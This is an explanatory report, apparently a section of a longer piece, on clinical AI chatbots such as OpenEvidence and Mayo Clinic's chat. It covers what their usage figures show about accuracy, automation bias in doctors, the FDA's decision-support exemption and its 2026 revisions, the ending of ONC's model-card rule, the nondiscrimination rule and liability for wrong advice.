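Daniel Nadler, who runs OpenEvidence, has called it a search engine rather than an "answer engine" because every answer comes with sources (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). The description is accurate only if doctors open the sources. Researchers rarely measure how often they do, as Nonalgorithmic notes, and there seem to be no good figures for any of these products. The companies could probably calculate it from their records of which links users click.

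Doctors seem to trust the product partly because of its sources. Nadler told MedCity News that they value its partnerships with journals they already know, such as the New England Journal of Medicine. But according to the French article, an editorial published with the JAMA study warns that citing a source does not show that the software interpreted it correctly or that the finding applies to the patient.

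According to datadrivenmed, about 21% of the physicians in one survey were highly skeptical of OpenEvidence, and psychiatrists raised the sharpest concerns, about bias and legal liability. This appears to be the survey that found OpenEvidence accounted for 45% of AI use. *Clinicians still cautious about AI in many areas of medicine* (Blum, 2026) reports that experts remained cautious in October.

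The editorial also raises the question of whether quick summaries help young doctors learn or let them skip the effort that builds clinical judgment. There is little direct evidence on this. Nonalgorithmic describes a brain-scanning study by Scarampi, Sachdeva and colleagues at University College London, in which 36 young adults looked at pictures and were then told either to remember them for a test, to forget them because there would be no test, or to rely on a reminder that would appear during the test.

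The researchers trained a program to distinguish remembering from forgetting in the scans. When people expected a reminder, the program classified 76% of the scans as forgetting. The participants seem to have stopped holding the pictures in mind when they expected a reminder, which is a sensible use of limited memory. But if the reminder is wrong, a person who hasn't kept the picture in mind can't check the reminder against memory.

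Remembering pictures for a short time is very different from learning medicine over several years. A doctor who looks up the same dose 20 times may well remember it. A better test would follow doctors in training who use a chatbot and compare how they do without it at the start and end. Ideally, another group would train without the chatbot, since nearly all doctors improve during training anyway.

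### What frequent use shows

OpenEvidence argues that its popularity proves its quality. In a July release, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in an independent Stanford-Harvard study had chosen it over all other AI chatbots combined. It also argued that doctors are expert judges who can tell within a few questions whether an AI product is good enough, and that they stop using products that fail them.

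About 90% of OpenEvidence's users in a given month come back the next. Doctors are busy and would probably abandon a product that was slow or obviously wrong. McKie and colleagues found that Mayo's own automatic advice went mostly unused in 2016, so building something that doctors open several times a week is an achievement.

But a doctor cannot judge accuracy from a few questions. If one answer in 20 contained a serious mistake, about 60% of doctors would see none in their first ten answers (0.95^10), and some of the others would not recognize the mistake they saw. They may never find out, because patients often recover despite a poor choice of treatment, or go elsewhere when they don't.

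Doctors may also keep using a product for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as because it saves time, costs nothing or makes them feel more confident. The systematic review found that OpenEvidence often reinforced decisions doctors had already made rather than changing them. This could spare a doctor an unnecessary call to a specialist, but the patient's treatment would stay the same. If the decision was wrong, the reassurance could do harm.

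Low use is just as hard to interpret. Doctors used SHAKED, an emergency department tool, less and less. The tool may have been accurate but not worth the time it took to open.

The more a product is used, the more its accuracy matters. If clinicians asked 30 million questions a month and 1% of the answers contained a serious mistake, there would be 300,000 such answers a month, and an update that halved the rate would prevent 150,000 of them. Early usage figures for Mayo's chat would show whether clinicians prefer it to the free one they already have. The figures would be more informative if Mayo also reported how often clinicians open the cited papers and how often they change an order after reading an answer.

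## What US law requires such a tool to show

US law may not require Mayo to prove to any regulator that its chat gives accurate answers. That depends mainly on whether the tool counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Other federal rules cover the makers of record systems and the hospitals that use decision support. If bad advice harms a patient, a court may have to decide who pays.

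### The four conditions for exemption

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker may then need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision support by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the act. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how it interprets the exemption. The maker must intend the software to meet all four of these conditions:

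- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies.
- It gives recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. Software that advises patients is a device.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

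The FDA applies these conditions to each function of a product, so Mayo's chat could be exempt while one of its 22 calculators is not. The maker usually decides whether a function qualifies, so an exempt product can reach hospitals without the FDA seeing any test results. The health secretary can end the exemption for a function that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but only after a period for public comment.

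Small differences in the data can change whether a tool meets the first condition. One blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. A photograph taken for a nonmedical purpose becomes a medical image if software analyzes it for a medical purpose. If Mayo let doctors upload photos of a rash, that feature would fail the first condition, although doctors could still describe the rash in words.

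The FDA also expects medical information to come from well-understood and accepted sources, which include reference material from accredited medical institutions. AskMayoExpert seems to fit that description. Information that a language model learned in training is harder to classify, and it may be the source of some details in the answers that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### What changed in 2026

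The FDA first issued final guidance on the exemption in 2022. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics including the senator who now chairs the health committee argued that the guidance added conditions Congress had not written. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January.

The most important change for a chatbot is in how the FDA treats software that makes a single recommendation. The FDA interprets the exemption as covering software that offers options, but not software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction. However, it now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An example is software that suggests one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

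Such software is still legally a device. The FDA has only chosen not to act against it and could reverse that choice without a new law. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker can propose another way to satisfy the act.

Lawyers differ on how much the revision matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. The updates seem substantial for a chatbot, because a doctor with a patient waiting often wants one answer.

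In August the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which writes text or creates images. According to a summary by Covington (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how strongly the software directs the user toward an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. An explanation of how a blood thinner works would rank low on both, while an instruction to double the dose would rank high.

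FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not yet change what the law requires. The agency says on the paper's webpage that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### A guideline question, a risk score and an emergency

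If a doctor asks what a guideline recommends for a patient with atrial fibrillation, and the chat summarizes the relevant passage and links to it, that use is probably exempt. The FDA's list of functions that can qualify includes reference information about a disease and software that matches a patient's details to a guideline. One of the FDA's examples is a prioritized list of treatments for atrial fibrillation.

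The answer is less clear if the guideline allows two drugs and the chat lists only one. The new policy on single recommendations would not apply, because more than one option is appropriate. A language model might also list both drugs one time and only one the next, and it is unclear how the FDA would classify software whose output varies this way.

The FDA treats a risk score from a published formula differently. Its example is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that this software meets every condition except the one on recommendations. A calculator for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation looks similar, so it is probably a device for which the FDA would not enforce its device requirements.

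That may not hold for all 22 calculators. The FDA would regulate the software in its example if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance. A score that helps a doctor decide whether someone with chest pain can go home is harder to classify, because it may predict events over several weeks but the doctor has to act on it at once. It may also be unclear how widely other specialists accept the evidence behind Mayo's own formulas.

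The exemption is unlikely to apply in an emergency. Suppose a patient arrives with signs of a stroke, and the doctor asks the tool whether to give a clot-dissolving drug now. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the condition on independent review, because the professional probably won't have time for that review. Faruq and Deoras give a similar example of software that uses a radiologist's report on a brain scan to indicate whether to start a specific drug. That software is a device even though a person read the scan. The policy on single recommendations doesn't change this, since it applies only when the software meets the other conditions.

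It is unclear whether the exemption covers a general chat that its maker doesn't promote for emergencies. The exemption depends on the maker's intent, but emergency doctors will predictably use such a tool, as they already use OpenEvidence. Mayo could exclude emergencies in its instructions, but a doctor treating a stroke is unlikely to read them. It could also make the chat refuse questions about emergencies, but that might do harm if the doctor has nobody else to ask.

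Mayo does not appear to have said publicly whether it considers the tool, or any part of it, a medical device. Zadeh's remark that the tool does not replace clinical judgment resembles the FDA's wording on recommendations, but it isn't a statement of regulatory status. A hospital could ask Mayo how it classifies the chat and each calculator, and why.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The FDA recommends that a maker meet the condition on independent review by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. The maker should also describe how it developed and validated the software, including the data it used and the results of clinical studies. The output for an individual patient should flag any missing or unexpected information. For example, if a doctor asks for the dose of a blood thinner without giving a kidney test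 result, the answer should make clear that the result is missing.

These recommendations were easier to follow with older software, because a program that applies a flow diagram can show each branch it took. A chatbot can link to a guideline, but the link does not show why the search returned that passage or what it left out. The FDA accepts a summary of the general approach, such as the use of machine learning, so a maker does not have to explain every word of an answer.

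The main objection is that busy clinicians may not review anything. The condition is that the maker intends the software to make review possible, so it can be met even if most doctors never open a source. Planted errors misled even doctors who had taken a course on evaluating AI answers. Faruq and Deoras acknowledge automation bias and note that urgency makes it worse, which is why the FDA excludes time-critical software. A 15-minute visit covering three problems may also leave too little time for review.

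The condition has a reasonable defense. If Congress had exempted only software whose users check every recommendation, even an electronic textbook would probably count as a device, because few doctors look up a textbook's references. FDA review also takes time and money, which could keep useful tools out of small hospitals. But the condition seems to protect patients less with a chatbot than with a textbook, because an editor has checked the textbook.

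The 2026 guidance partly addresses the problem by recommending that makers put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader. A doctor is more likely to check one highlighted sentence than a long guideline. A better safeguard would be to test the product with some deliberately wrong answers and measure how many of them doctors catch in the time they normally have. In 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US doctors, called for an independent body to judge whether a tool's explanations are good enough, so that hospitals would not have to rely on the developer's claims.

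### Disclosure rules for record systems

A second set of rules applies to companies that make health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

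Since January 2025, makers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, often called a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes them, and they include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Makers also have to manage the tool's risks.

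Both requirements are still in force in early December 2026 but will end soon. ONC finalized a rule called HTI-5 in October that removes them on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors. The rule is milder than ONC's original plan in other respects. It removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back.

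ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. ONC also argued that algorithm safety should be left to the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The first reason is true but not very persuasive. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. A doctor does not need to read about training data during a visit, but someone should read about it before the hospital buys the tool. The argument about the FDA is weaker still, because many decision support tools are exempt from its review. For those tools, a hospital could lose the model card and have no FDA review in its place.

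It is unclear whether the card requirement ever covered Mayo's tool. The requirement applies to predictive tools, including AI systems, that a developer supplies as part of certified record software, as Covington (2026) explained when ONC proposed the change. If a record company includes Mayo's chat in its own product, the requirement could apply until 28 December. If a hospital instead gets the chat from Mayo and connects it to its records, the record company may not have to give the hospital any information about the chat.

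After that date, a hospital can still require the 31 items in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again whenever the model changes. A large hospital system may get them, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may have no staff who can judge the answers.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often their staff override a tool. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for certain treatments shows why. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not (22 of every 38). Approving payment is a different task from advising a doctor, but without such records nobody would have known how often the reviewers disagreed with the AI.

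### The nondiscrimination rule

Hospitals have their own duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both paper flow charts and chatbots. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. HTI-5 leaves this duty in place, and Nonalgorithmic describes it as the only federal minimum left for decision support outside the FDA's review.

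This rule clearly matters for calculators such as the CHA2DS2-VASc stroke score, which gives a woman one point more than a man with the same history. The rule does not ban such a formula, and there may be good medical reasons for it. But specialists can disagree about those reasons, and European heart guidelines dropped the point for sex in 2024. A hospital should know that the score uses sex and be able to explain why it still relies on the score.

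A chatbot is harder to assess because it has no fixed list of inputs. A doctor may mention a patient's race or disability in one question and leave it out of the next. The hospital could ask the same question several times, changing only that detail, and see whether the advice changes without a medical reason. Whether a hospital has made a reasonable effort depends partly on its size, its resources and what the developer has told it. The end of the model card requirement could therefore make this duty harder to fulfill.

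### Who may be liable for wrong advice

Suppose the chat recommends the full dose of a blood thinner for the 80-year-old woman with failing kidneys who should get half. The doctor prescribes it, and she has a serious bleed. State law mostly determines who has to compensate her, and there are three obvious candidates:

- The doctor is liable for malpractice if a reasonably careful doctor would have noticed the mistake and the mistake caused the bleed. Following a computer's advice is not a defense in itself.
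- The hospital may be liable for the negligence of a doctor it employs. It may also be negligent itself, for example if it ignored earlier reports of wrong doses.
- The supplier may be liable for careless design or a defective product. This is usually the hardest claim to win, because courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and the supplier can argue that the doctor made the decision.

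When Mayo's own doctors use the tool, Mayo is both the hospital and the supplier. At an outside hospital, it is only the supplier, and the contract may determine which organization bears the cost. The patient would also need to prove what answer the doctor got from the chat. Because the tool changes daily, the case could depend on a saved copy of the original answer.

The FDA exemption doesn't protect a supplier from such a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks many claims under state law. Exempt software has no such approval, so its supplier cannot use that defense.

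Under a 2019 AMA policy, responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. If a hospital requires doctors to use a system and the doctors cannot reduce the risk themselves, the hospital should be liable. Developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for failures and carry insurance. In 2023, the AMA's board added that doctors' liability for using AI should be limited and follow existing malpractice law. The policy on developers does not clearly cover Mayo's chat, which advises a doctor and does not act on its own.

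The AMA has a good argument when the doctor could not have found the error. Only the supplier can see that the search returned an outdated passage, or test thousands of answers before an update. If doctors are held liable for these errors, the supplier has less reason to prevent them.

Suppliers can reply that the doctor examines the patient, knows details missing from the question and can reject the advice. A doctor who faced no liability would have less reason to check it. If suppliers have to insure against every wrong answer, they may also charge more or withdraw from risky specialties, which would hurt small hospitals most. The AMA also represents the doctors whose liability it wants to limit.

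Both sides are partly right, because responsibility depends on the type of error. A doctor should notice a dose ten times too high, and the supplier should be responsible for a citation that looks sound but leaves out half the rule. A contract that gives the hospital all the liability while the supplier keeps its test results private is harder to defend.

Doctors may also worry about being sued for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. In a 2021 experiment, the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and harmed a patient. Accepting the advice made the doctor seem more reasonable when the AI recommended standard care, but rejecting it gave no similar protection when the AI recommended something unusual. The participants were not a real jury and heard no expert witnesses,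 but the result suggests that fear of a lawsuit could push doctors to follow a chatbot even when they have doubts.
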